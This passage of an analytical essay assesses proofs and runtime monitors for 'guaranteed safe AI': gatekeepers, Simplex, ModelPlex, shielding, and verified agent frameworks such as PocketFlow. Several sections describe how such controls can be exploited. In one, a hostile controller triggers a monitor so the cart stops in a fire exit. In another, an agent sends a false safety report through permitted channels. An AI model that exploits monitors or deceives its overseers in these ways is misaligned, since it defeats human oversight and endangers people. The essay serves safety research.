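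This theorem is about needless refusal. It doesn't show that a sound gatekeeper lets anything dangerous through, so it isn't proof that guarantees fail. Pérez-Acle also gives the condition under which a gatekeeper can do its job. It needs a checkable list that includes every obligatory program, meaning every program it has to admit, and no forbidden ones. It may admit or reject any other program. The verifier for eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside an operating-system kernel, works this way by rejecting whatever it can't prove safe.

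The share of safe systems that a gatekeeper refuses in practice depends on the programs and on the list. In an exhaustive check of 483,641 very short programs, Pérez-Acle's sound methods settled 98.2 per cent of the safety cases and made no errors. Among small finite systems, a cruder list that admits only systems with no forbidden operation let in 71.9 per cent of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. These figures are not direct evidence about AI agents, whose programs are neither random nor tiny, but they suggest that a gatekeeper refuses few safe programs when the code is ordinary and many when someone has written the code to confuse it.

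If programs may run for only T steps, a gatekeeper can decide every case by running each program for T steps, but any gatekeeper that is always right must take about that long on some programs. The cart's designers can avoid most of this work by choosing the controller from a simple family, such as a table of distances and speeds, but they can't do so when an AI writes arbitrary code.

### Viruses and persuasion

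Ammann's virus check is a harder test of over-approximation than the cart. It looks for any pairing of viral and cell-surface proteins that could let the virus into the cell. For each pairing, it models only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, which Ammann calls a form of sound over-approximation.

A model that rejects harmless sequences is broad but not necessarily sound. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the surface of human cells, so a model that listed surface proteins but not the sugars attached to them could accept influenza. Biologists know about sialic acid and would add it, just as the cart's engineers could add hidden people, but the improved model would still accept a virus that enters cells by an undiscovered route. The same check can therefore reject a gene therapy and accept a pathogen.

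A test for binding alone would needlessly reject many useful drugs, so Ammann's fuller plan is to develop an antibody against each potentially threatening protein and forbid synthesis only where no antibody works. Points of care would make the antibodies on demand, and a monitoring network would look for the threats. This would make the screening less restrictive, but safety would then depend on antibodies, hospitals and surveillance working in time, and each of those needs its own model. Ammann presents the plan only as an illustration.

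Human psychology is harder to bound than physical movement. Ammann wants the approach to contain AI systems that may be able to model and exploit it. If such a system's output reaches a human reader, the world model has to include how the reader might respond. A cautious modeller can cap how fast people run because bodies have measurable limits, but nobody has a comparable limit on what a text can persuade people to do. If the model allows any response, almost no message will pass the safety check, but if it allows only a list of reasonable responses, it leaves out manipulation, the risk it was built to cover.

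One of Ammann's other proposals avoids the problem by restricting the output. The verifier requires a proof that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it at most one bit of influence. A looser version would limit the number of acceptable answers, though even 20 bits of freedom allow about a million messages. Requiring uniqueness is a good idea for a question with a unique answer, because it doesn't need any theory of the reader. It can't cover advice, negotiation or ordinary conversation, where many answers are acceptable.

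### Keeping to well-understood domains

Ammann largely accepts these limits. He says the approach works best where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate. It is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers averages out their differences. He also says the AI should not be capable of discovering and exploiting new physical principles by computation alone. He thereby concedes the point about missing variables, since no world model can include physics that only the AI knows. He adds that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of systems, including power grids and water supplies.

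Narrowing the claim in this way is sensible and makes it much easier to believe, but the law of large numbers has conditions, such as sufficient independence between households. If each of a million households has an independent 1 per cent chance of running a kettle, the expected number is 10,000, and a cap of 10,500 is very safe. If half of them are watching the same football match, enough will turn on their kettles at half-time to exceed the cap. An AI that sets electricity prices could produce the same effect by giving every household the same reason to act at once. A conservative model would have to allow for this possibility, which past average behaviour wouldn't reveal.

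Solid science can also leave out something that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a success for theory, because about 25 per cent of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of civil engineering later cut the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge designers are good at over-approximating loads, but in 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fell in a wind much weaker than the steady wind its designers had allowed for. They had not modelled how the wind could make the deck twist.

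## Runtime checking: theorems and simulation experiments

Advocates also answer the gap argument by proposing to keep checking the proof's premises while the system runs. A runtime monitor compares sensor readings with what the world model allows. If the two disagree, a fallback controller takes over, usually a simple one that engineers have analysed thoroughly. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on this approach. For the table-tennis robot, a monitor could detect bounces that deviate from the spring model and switch the robot to a backup controller.

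The designers now only need to detect that a history is leaving M while they can still intervene. This is a weaker requirement than R ⊆ M holding forever, but it isn't always easy to meet.

### Simplex

Most of this work builds on the Simplex architecture. As Crenshaw (2008) describes it, Lui Sha's 2001 paper proposed switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's seminar slides on Sha's paper, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but not quicksort, which is fast. They can run quicksort and pass its output to bubble sort, which does almost no work if the list is already in order.

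Sha used a quantitative model to argue for keeping the trusted part simple. In his model, a program of complexity C, on which programmers spend effort E, runs for time t without failing with probability e^(−kCt/E), where k is a constant. If kCt = 1 and E = 10, a single program is 90 per cent reliable. If three teams split the effort and the system takes a majority vote, each version is 74 per cent reliable and the system only 83 per cent. But if a perfect test checks each version's output and the system uses any version that passes, reliability rises to 98 per cent. Nearly all the benefit comes from the test, and Sha conceded that a perfect test is hard to get.

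For a physical system, the test must trigger the switch while the fallback can still recover. As Foo puts it, a car can't avoid a wall by stopping just before it hits. The states from which the fallback can recover form the recovery region. For a system with linear dynamics, engineers look for a function V(x) = xᵀPx that always decreases while the fallback is in control, where x is the displacement of the state from its target and P is a positive definite matrix. The state then cannot leave any ellipsoid of the form V(x) ≤ c. The engineers find the largest such ellipsoid that fits inside the safe states, and use its boundary to decide when to switch.

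If the fallback takes over inside the ellipsoid, the system is guaranteed to stay safe and settle at its target, however badly the high-performance controller behaves. For this guarantee to hold, the monitor must measure the whole state x often enough that the system can't cross the boundary unnoticed. In the version by Yang, Islam and colleagues, the switching logic samples the state at every time step. The recovery time may also matter. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, complain that existing designs set no deadline for recovery, and propose fallback controllers that meet one.

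Simplex also depends on an accurate model of the machine, a condition that the sorting example hides because a list contains everything that matters to sorting it. The ellipsoid comes from a model of how the machine responds to its controls. If a part wears out and the machine responds differently, the ellipsoid may be wrong, but Simplex will still switch to the fallback only when the state reaches the ellipsoid's boundary. Simplex was designed to catch a bad controller, and it catches a bad model only if the error happens to drive the state towards the boundary while the fallback still works.

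### Checking the plan instead of the controller

Proving that a fallback controller is safe can be very difficult when the dynamics are nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and an unverified baseline controller adds a sequence of commands meant to bring the system to safety. A decision module checks the combined plan against a model of the system. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the stored plan.

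The safety theorem is proved by induction. A plan is permanently safe if, under every disturbance the model allows, the system stays within its limits while it carries out the plan and then repeats the last command forever. If the system starts with a permanently safe plan, and the module only replaces it with another permanently safe plan, then the system always has one and never leaves its limits. Neither controller has to be correct, and the same proof holds even if the advanced controller is designed to cause an accident.

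Ammann cites this design in reply to the complaint that proofs will cover only short periods, and notes that the advanced controller needs verification over as few as two time steps. But the stored plan must be safe for all later time. Mehmood and colleagues note that where standing still counts as safe, a plan that ends in a stop meets this condition. In other cases they use geometry, for example by checking that aircraft end up flying apart. Proving safety over an infinite horizon is manageable when the system has an easy state to wait in. The warehouse cart can wait safely by stopping, unless it blocks a fire exit.

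The theorem alone doesn't make the system useful, because a module that rejects every new plan satisfies it. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller is never overridden if it always leaves a permanently safe plan available, the baseline controller always finds such a plan, and the module accepts every such plan. Real components don't fully meet these conditions, so the question is how often the module intervenes.

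Two simulations tested the design. In one, robots on a circle of radius 10 had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. With seven robots, the baseline controller produced an unsafe plan at step 11, and the stored plan brought all seven out safely. With twelve, the module overrode the controllers ten times, and all the robots still reached their targets. The smallest separation was 1.724 units.

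The other simulation used a detailed model of F-16 aircraft that started around a circle and flew towards each other. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks made for collision avoidance between two aircraft. When these networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. With black-box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the minimum separation was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone failed again, while black-box Simplex kept all the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. In a four-aircraft case that both versions handled safely, black-box Simplex let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended routes, so their minimum separation was 1,600 feet, compared with 5,342 feet under the networks alone.

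These results are good evidence that the module can handle bad controllers, but they don't show much about how it copes with an inaccurate model. The simulated F-16s obeyed the same equations that the module used to check them, so their behaviour could not depart from the model. The margins were also thin, with only 0.024 units to spare in the twelve-robot run. When Mehmood and colleagues separately tested how long it takes to allow for uncertainty, they let disturbances move each robot by up to 0.02 in each direction per step. Two robots pushed towards each other by that much would have used up the margin in a single step. The module can include such disturbances in its check, which took only about 2 milliseconds for seven robots, but it would then have rejected more plans.

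Simulation speed also limits how far ahead the module can check. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. If the laptop simulates fifteen aircraft one after another, the speed falls to under four times real time, so it can look ahead about seven seconds in the two seconds between decisions. If a check runs out of time, the module falls back on its stored plan, which reduces progress but not safety.

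### Deriving the monitor from the proof

Unlike either form of Simplex, ModelPlex checks whether the world is behaving as the model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, start with a system already proved safe in a model and use a theorem prover to extract from that model a formula that a computer can evaluate on sensor readings. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the resulting monitors serve the same purpose as Simplex monitors, but have their own correctness proofs and check compliance with the whole model, including the physics.

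Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. It holds m litres and currently contains x. A controller sets the flow f, in litres per second, and can change it again after at most ε seconds. The model allows any flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε, since a higher flow could make the tank overflow before then. After t seconds, the tank should contain x + ft litres.

Let m = 100, x = 99.6 and ε = 0.5. Then the highest permitted flow is 0.8. If the real controller commands a flow of 0.9, a controller monitor discards the command and substitutes one that the proof covers. Suppose instead that the controller commands 0.4, so the level after half a second should be 99.8. If the sensor reads 99.9, a model monitor reports behavior outside the model, perhaps caused by a leaking inlet valve. The tank hasn't overflowed, and the fallback can open the drain.

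Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive readings passes the model monitor, then the latest state is safe. This replaces the conditional proof's assumption about all possible runs with a check on the current one. But the theorem covers only readings already taken. When a pair fails, the theorem no longer applies, and the harm may already have occurred. If a pipe bursts and pours in 2 litres per second, the level goes from 99.6 to 100.6 between two readings, and the model monitor detects the problem only after water has spilled onto the floor.

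A prediction monitor is meant to prevent this. It approves a command only if the system would stay safe until the next check even if reality deviated from the model by some bounded amount. With a bound of 0.2 litres per second on the extra flow, the highest permitted command in the example drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The theorem for this monitor guarantees safety throughout the interval as long as the deviation stays within the bound. The burst pipe exceeds the bound, so the guarantee does not cover it. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that safety guarantees are impossible without a bound on how far the world can deviate from the model between checks.

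The model gap is therefore smaller, but it remains. Instead of having to be right about how the tank behaves at all times, the designers now have to be right about how far off their model can be within half a second, which is often much easier to know. They also need readings of every variable that the model changes, checks no more than ε apart, and a fallback that has been proved safe.

Real sensors are noisy. If an exact model predicts a level of 99.8 litres and the sensor reads 99.79, the monitor raises an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer say that monitors for exact models would switch to the fallback rather often, and show how to add sensor error, clock drift and fluctuating flow to the model so that only larger deviations raise an alarm. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that can't measure everything directly. In those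 systems, the monitor detects a violation through its physical effects. In the model, the system would be able to recover if the fallback could step in at the moment the violation began.

Most of the evaluation in the 2016 paper concerns whether the theorem prover can produce monitors automatically for models of the water tank, cruise control, speed limits, trains and a ground robot. It also includes a simulated tank in which an unsafe controller and a small deviation from the model would cause an overflow if the monitors didn't intervene. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof down to the executable controller, using three theorem provers to keep the trusted base small, and ran the result on commodity robots. Their stated aim was to leave only the faithfulness of the physical model to be trusted, and to check that with monitors at runtime. This approach deals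 well with errors in the proof chain.

### The cart and the runner

The cart example, with slightly more precise figures than before, shows how much a monitor can help. The cart measures a person's speed from two scans 0.1 seconds apart, then brakes evenly from 2 m/s to a stop in one second. Its proof assumes that people move no faster than 2 m/s, so the cart normally brakes when someone is 4 m away.

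Suppose someone now runs towards the cart at 5 m/s. In the 1.1 seconds the cart takes to stop, the runner covers 5.5 m and the cart covers 0.2 m before braking and 1 m while braking. The cart must therefore detect the runner from at least 6.7 m away. Without a monitor, it would continue until the runner was 4 m away and then fail to stop in time. A monitor makes the cart brake as soon as it measures a speed that the model rules out, so if the runner comes into view at 10 m, the cart stops before the runner reaches it.

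Suppose instead that the runner comes out from behind a shelf 4 m away. The monitor works as designed and raises the alarm a tenth of a second later. About half a second after that, the two collide, with the cart still moving at roughly 1 m/s. The cart could have avoided the collision only by passing the shelf at 1.2 m/s or less, and the engineers would have slowed it there only if they had already considered that somebody might run out.

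People can also start running when they are already close. If nobody accelerates faster than 5 m/s², a person walking towards the cart at 2 m/s could cover 5.2 m in 1.1 seconds. Adding the cart's own 1.2 m raises the required braking threshold from 4 m to about 6.5 m. In the busy aisle from the previous section, the cart could then drive about 7 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent under a conservative model alone, which assumes that anybody might be running at 8 m/s. The monitor roughly quadruples the driving time for the same top running speed, but it requires an assumption about acceleration and a clear view of at least 10 m, and the cart is still stationary most of the time.

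Runtime checks can't detect a mismatch between the model and the world when the sensor readings are consistent with the model. If a person is crouching behind a pallet, no reading contradicts the model, so every check passes and the cart runs the person over. The theorem about the model monitor still holds for the variables that the scanner reports. Comparing the moon's echoes at Thule with a model of missile echoes might well have revealed no mismatch either.

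Other modeling errors become visible only when it is too late to use the fallback. If the cart's brakes have worn to half their strength, stopping takes two seconds and 2 m, and the cart would need 6.4 m to avoid even a walking person. A monitor can detect the weak braking only once the cart is braking, when someone is already 4 m away. In general, if a fallback is used only in emergencies, the model's assumptions about it go unchecked until then. The obvious remedy here is to test the brakes at the start of each shift.

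The fire exit case is worse because the monitor can cause the harm. The monitor compares the world with the world model and does not check whether people would find the outcome acceptable. If it raises an alarm while the cart is crossing the exit, the fallback stops the cart there. An advanced controller trying to block the exit would only need to trigger an alarm at the right moment. Black-box Simplex would carry out the stop, and the result would count as safe under its theorem.

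False alarms make this more likely, and reducing them delays detection. Suppose each scan locates a person with a random error of 3 cm (standard deviation). A speed calculated from two scans 0.1 seconds apart then has an error of about 0.42 m/s. Somebody walking towards the cart at a normal 1.4 m/s would appear to exceed 2 m/s on about 8 per cent of checks, which at ten checks a second means a false alarm nearly every second. If the monitor uses scans half a second apart, the error falls to 0.085 m/s and these alarms practically disappear. But detection then takes 0.4 seconds longer, during which the cart and the runner close another 2.8 m, so the runner has to be in view at 9.5 m instead of 6.7 m. Raising the alarm threshold to 3.5 m/s would avoid the delay, but the monitor would then miss most readings from someone jogging at 3 m/s, who is already too fast for the 4 m braking rule.

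### Controllers that learn

The methods so far assume that someone wrote the controller, or at least that it has stopped changing. Shielding extends the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The designers start with all the states that don't violate the specification. They remove any state from which the environment could force a violation whatever the system does next, and repeat this until no such states remain. The shield then blocks every action that could lead out of the remaining set. The system can learn freely within that set, and the guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards. But the designers calculate the set from a list of moves the environment can make. If the environment makes a move that isn't on the list, the shield may allow an action it should have blocked.

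Nathan Fulton and André Platzer took up that problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). Their learning agent controlled a car's speed in a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control. While a ModelPlex monitor found that observations fitted the model used in the proof, the agent could choose only actions that the proof allowed. When the monitor found a violation, the agent stopped pursuing efficiency and tried to learn how to return to states that the model described. The proof applies only while observations fit the model, so this attempt to return has no formal guarantee, though it may be the best available option.

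In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer gave the agent several verified models instead of one. The agent takes only actions that are safe in all the models it hasn't yet ruled out, and discards a model when observations contradict it. For the cart, one model might say that people walk and another that they run. If the cart sees someone running, it discards the first model and continues with a proof that still applies. This is a better response to surprise than stopping, but it requires at least one of the models to be right. The Bayesian theorems require the same realizability assumption, but with a much longer list of hypotheses.

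The problem becomes harder when the world model is learned. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. The robot's internal state loses track of the obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner picks it. By the time the error shows, the delay in carrying out commands may leave too little time to stop. This resembles the case of the runner behind the shelf, except that the robot may have detected the obstacle before losing track of it.

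A monitor can easily miss this kind of error. Some learned models predict only what helps with the task, such as the expected reward. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can be identical for predicting reward but differ in something that safety depends on. A monitor that checks only those predictions would detect nothing wrong. They also warn that planning and evaluation can fail together when they share data and internal representations. If the monitor uses the same network that left out the obstacle, it will also classify the path as clear. So a monitor should probably have its own sensors, or at least its own way of interpreting them, as engineers have long done with backup equipment.

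### Is an open world too open?

In a comment that Ammann quotes, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world because the proof would need "perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification", which he says is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. Quantifying it perfectly would require an exact measure of how much information a system lacks, including about things it has never encountered.

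Ammann answers that the specification needn't capture safety in general. It can list the acceptable states in one setting, and with black-box Simplex it need only be shown that the system stays where the backup can recover it. Narrow AI tools could also look for surprising consequences and gaps in the specification. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that safety is too vague to specify, but Dietterich's point is about knowledge of the environment. Recoverability depends on that knowledge too, because the set of recoverable states is derived from the same model.

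ModelPlex suggests a better reply. Its theorems use no probabilities, only bounds such as people's maximum running speed and acceleration, so "perfect" in Dietterich's comment overstates what is required. His case is still strong where nobody can give a bound, and an open environment more or less consists of such cases.

Engineers could instead test the monitor. Suppose they stage 100 surprises in the warehouse, and the cart detects the problem and stops safely each time. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the monitor fails on fewer than 3 per cent of surprises like those. In the earlier illustration, where each gap added 10⁻³ to the daily risk, the monitor would cut the model gap's share to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and leave the specification gap's share unchanged, roughly halving the total. That reduction would be well worth having, but the engineers can only stage surprises they have thought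 of, and the 3 per cent bound doesn't apply to the rest.

A sceptical commenter on Ammann's post, evidently Hatfield-Dodds (a later commenter agrees with "Zac"), raises another objection. He thinks runtime monitoring and anomaly detection are an excellent idea, but that they "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This doesn't follow, because the guarantee is conditional on the model and the monitor checks that condition. Someone can consistently believe the theorem and want the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer need both, since without a proof they couldn't tell which deviations matter.

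The objection is fairer as a comment on how advocates present their work. Calling a system guaranteed safe when it needs a monitor invites people to mistake the proved bound for the risk of an accident. A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI concedes something similar, comparing the layers of protection it produces to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that other layers should cover. The commenter adds that "guaranteed-safe" is a misnomer if people accept this description.

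The proposal to verify the system again after each short period, and shut it down if verification fails, involves a trade-off. Shorter periods are easier to verify but leave less time to prepare the next proof, and Ammann expects the right balance to vary. The shutdown must also be safe, so each proof has to cover the time needed to reach a safe state, which sets a lower limit on the period. That time is 1.1 seconds for the cart, and for an aircraft it includes finding somewhere to land. Some actions have no safe state to return to. An AI system that has just sent a persuasive message or published a dangerous DNA sequence can be switched off a second later, while its latest proof is still valid, but the message or sequence will remain in circulation.

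## A case study: proofs about the software boundary around an AI agent

Advocates' third reply to the gap argument is to prove something that hardly depends on the AI or the world. The cart's proof needed a limit on running speed because its specification was about people, but a specification about which commands a piece of software passes on needs no such limit. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents, and Moon presented it at the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly series on provable safety.

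An AI agent usually consists of a language model and an agentic framework, which is ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions such as reading a file. Nobody knows how to prove much about the model. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) warns that verifying safety over everything an open-ended system might do may be intractable, "or achievable only vacuously". It proposes proving properties of a small mechanism around the system instead. Moon and Varshney use the framework as that mechanism and compare it to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity if active control fails.

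### Treating the AI as a source of arbitrary actions

Suppose the warehouse uses an agent to plan the cart's jobs. The agent can read order files and call a few tools, one of which sends the cart to a numbered bay. The framework accepts only typed actions, which have a fixed format, such as "read" plus a file path or "call" plus a tool's name.

The verifier models the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any action of the right type at any step. Verification researchers call this "havoc". The proof has to cover every sequence of these actions, so it holds whether the AI is competent, confused or hostile.

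This is the most extreme form of nondeterminism. A world model that allowed anything to happen made every useful proof about the cart impossible, because the cart can't stop a person from appearing in front of it. The framework, however, can block the AI's requests before they take effect, so the model can include everything the AI might request without making the guarantee vacuous.

Testing can't match this coverage because there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible paths of 100 characters drawn from 64 symbols. The proof covers them all by reasoning about the one check that every path goes through.

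The method applies only to what Moon and Varshney call boundary-enforceable properties. These may depend on the action, its arguments, its effect and the state of the framework, but not on what the AI's text means.

### The theorem and one refused request

The proof uses two models of the framework. The abstract model is a short description of safe behaviour that tracks which files the agent has read, which tools it has called and how many steps it has taken. The operational model describes the software in more detail, including its position in the workflow. A boundary event is either an effect the framework emits or a marker that it did nothing.

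Suppose the agent may read files only in /warehouse/orders, and the AI requests /office/payroll.csv. The operational model checks the path, rejects the request and emits a "no effect" event. The abstract model also emits "no effect" for the same request. The policy holds because the agent has not read a forbidden file. If the AI requests /warehouse/orders/monday.csv instead, both models emit a read event and add the path to their records.

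Refinement means that the two models stay matched in this way. It has three conditions:

1. The initial states match.
2. If two states match and the operational model takes a step on some action, the abstract model can take a step on the same action, with a matching event and a matching next state.
3. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the operational step satisfies the operational policy.

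The soundness theorem has two premises: the abstract model obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and the operational model refines the abstract model. Together they imply that every step of the operational model obeys the policy, no matter which AI chooses the actions.

The proof is by induction on the steps of an arbitrary run of the operational model. The run's initial state matches the abstract one, and by the second condition, each action has a matching abstract step. These steps form an abstract run with exactly the same actions. The first premise applies to that run, and by the third condition, the result also holds for the operational model.

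Like the theorem for black-box Simplex, this one doesn't require the system to be useful, since a framework that refuses everything satisfies it. The theorem also covers only the operational model. A corollary extends it to the deployed system if every externally visible effect corresponds to some event in the model, but most of what could go wrong in the real world would violate that condition.

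### The proof for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that represents an agent's workflow as a graph of steps. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and compiled the verified program to Python.

The policy lets the agent read only paths under a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. One of the two example agents reads files, and the other retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the workflow. When run on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled Python recorded only permitted events.

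Moon and Varshney believe this is the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. The result is real but small. A careful programmer could review 100 lines by hand, so most of the safety probably comes from the narrow interface, which accepts only four kinds of action. The proof should matter more for a large framework such as LangChain, where a reviewer could easily miss a case, but Moon and Varshney leave verifying one to future work.

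They also point out that an interface with a general-purpose command shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". The proof would then establish only that the agent used the shell, which could do almost anything. To establish more, a gatekeeper would have to judge arbitrary programs, and Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that it could never approve all the safe ones. Checking a tool's name against a list avoids that problem.

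### Every effect must pass through the interface

The corollary's condition is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces this long-standing security requirement to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation, which requires an authorization check on every access to a protected object. The paper adds that mediation is complete only if isolation leaves the agent no other way to act.

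The framework's proof can't establish isolation, since it describes only what the framework does. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) has a similar theorem, which holds if every operation waits for release before acting on the outside world. The paper compares ways to meet that condition. Programmers can route every tool call through a single gate. They can add an automatic check for calls that skip the gate, though this mainly catches accidents. The strongest option is to isolate the tools at the operating system or network level, so that they can reach only the gate.

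That option requires trusting the operating system instead of programmers. Moon and Varshney cite a privilege flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. They recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox. The sandbox limits the damage from faults below the boundary but has no proof of its own.

The rest of the trusted base is fairly short. It includes the policy, the definitions that match the two models, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the AI's raw output into a typed action. The Python runtime, operating system and hardware must also work correctly, and auditors have found faults in the trusted parts of other verified software. The operational model leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware faults. The rule about folders also depends on the operating system, because the proof concerns the name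 of a path and the operating system decides which file that name refers to.

*Proof of Execution* (2026) makes such assumptions more explicit. Its soundness bound has named error terms for deployment, including one for the chance that the log of the agent's actions is incomplete. The bound resembles the sum of failure probabilities in the first section, and someone still has to estimate its terms.

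Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable, because it depends only on whether deterministic code matches its specification. They are right about the theorem, but their claim is less convincing about the remaining risk. A flaw in the operating system may be harmless while the AI is too weak to notice it, but serious once a stronger AI looks for it. Omohundro's own warning that powerful AI will find and exploit every vulnerability also applies to the software the proof relies on.

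### Permitted actions with bad results

Suppose the planning agent sends the cart to bay 7, which is in front of the fire exit. The tool it uses is on the approved list, so the action satisfies the policy. The engineers could add a rule against bay 7, since the method allows rules about an action's arguments, but whoever writes the rule must first know where the exit is and realize that it matters. The rule therefore still depends on a world model, the one its writer has in mind.

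Several related systems divide the work in the same way. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that its rule checker returns "true" exactly when the agent's history satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. This rules out errors in applying a rule, but not in choosing one. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) makes the organisation responsible for whether the policy expresses the right rule. It also concedes that its controls don't by themselves stop an agent from pursuing a harmful aim through individually legitimate steps.

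The content of messages is a bigger omission. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation because checking them means interpreting what the AI wrote. If the agent sends the warehouse manager a false safety report, the report passes the framework's checks as a permitted message to a permitted recipient.

This kind of case isn't rare. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) judged that 28.2 per cent of agent runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in another required content inspection, which no formal monitor could provide. The benchmarks include deliberate attacks, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary agents cause such problems.

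*Kairos* (2026) explicitly distinguishes confining an agent from deciding whether an effect matches what the user wanted. It guarantees confinement even against a fully adversarial agent. For the second task, the system uses a separate judge when the policy doesn't settle the matter. The paper assumes that the judge is benign but not that it is correct, and offers no guarantee for this part.

A formal policy can also have no bearing on the system it was written for. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal definitions and proofs, and used three checks to reject bad ones. The definitions had to be well formed, and the proof had to fail both when the researchers removed its substance and when they planted an error in it.

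For the document-retrieval agent, one version passed all three checks with a safety rule that restricted nothing. The template it started from had a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools, but nothing for documents. The language model left the list of tool calls unchanged at every step, so it stayed empty. The rule "every tool call is approved" was therefore true only because the list contained no calls. Nothing checked the agent's document reads, which the rule should have covered.

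Oddly, this happened when the language model could see the agent's code. It distinguished documents from tool calls and didn't use the field for documents. Without the code, it used the tool list to stand for documents and produced a meaningful rule. Moon and Varshney also propose checking that each rule applies to something in at least one state the system can reach. That should catch an empty list, but it wouldn't catch one that records the wrong things.

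### A list of approved DNA sequences

Omohundro's approved list for DNA synthesis machines, mentioned earlier, applies the same method to a physical device, but it is narrower than the original proposal. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wrote that the machines "would not operate without a proof of safety", and that AI design tools would produce only designs "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, therefore reasonably read the paper as promising proofs about safety in the real world.

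In the later version, from the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a gatekeeper between the AI and the machine simply checks whether each requested sequence is on the biosafety board's list. The proof then has to show only that every sequence the machine makes is on the list. This involves comparing strings of letters and requires no biology, whereas Ammann's proposal to model viral proteins requires a great deal. As with PocketFlow, the request can come from any AI.

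An approved list also protects better than a forbidden list against dangerous sequences that nobody has recognized. Such a sequence won't be on either list, so a machine that blocks only forbidden sequences would make it, while one that makes only approved sequences would not.

The machine also refuses nearly every harmless sequence, because there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 100 DNA letters and no board could review more than a tiny fraction of them. A researcher who wants a new sequence has to wait for approval. The board could save time by approving whole families of sequences under a general rule, but it would then be vouching for sequences that no member had examined, and the rule would need biological evidence to support it.

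If the board approves a harmful sequence by mistake, the proof offers no protection, because the specification permits making that sequence. Leaving the biological judgement to the board makes sense only as long as its members are able to judge. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the specifications, "but assisted by AGI", meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. If the board relies on such a system to tell it which sequences are safe, it has to assume that the system's advice is honest and competent. The guarantee then depends again on an assumption about the AI's behaviour, which the proof had removed.

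The mediation assumption is also harder to satisfy for a technology than for one program. Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware, which they call a provable contract, to check compliance before a device acts. That could work for a single machine if its hardware resists tampering. But Omohundro says that today's machines let anybody synthesize anything, so putting a gatekeeper on new machines protects the public only if governments and manufacturers also deal with the machines that lack one. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global industry standards, which cannot be established by proving a theorem about a gatekeeper.

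### What removing the AI from the assumptions gains

Suppose the planning agent does 10,000 runs a day and requests a forbidden file in one run in 1,000. A filter that catches 99 per cent of these requests would miss one about every ten days. If an update then made the agent request a forbidden file on every run, the filter would miss about 100 a day, even at the same accuracy. Provided its assumptions hold, the verified framework would let none through its interface in either case, without anyone having to predict what the update would do.

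This is a large improvement on methods that depend on how the AI behaves. It also partly addresses the earlier worry that a strong optimiser may find the rare plan that a world model gets wrong. Even if an AI searches every typed action, it won't find one that makes the framework break its policy. It can still search for permitted actions that do harm, and a better optimiser will presumably find more of them.

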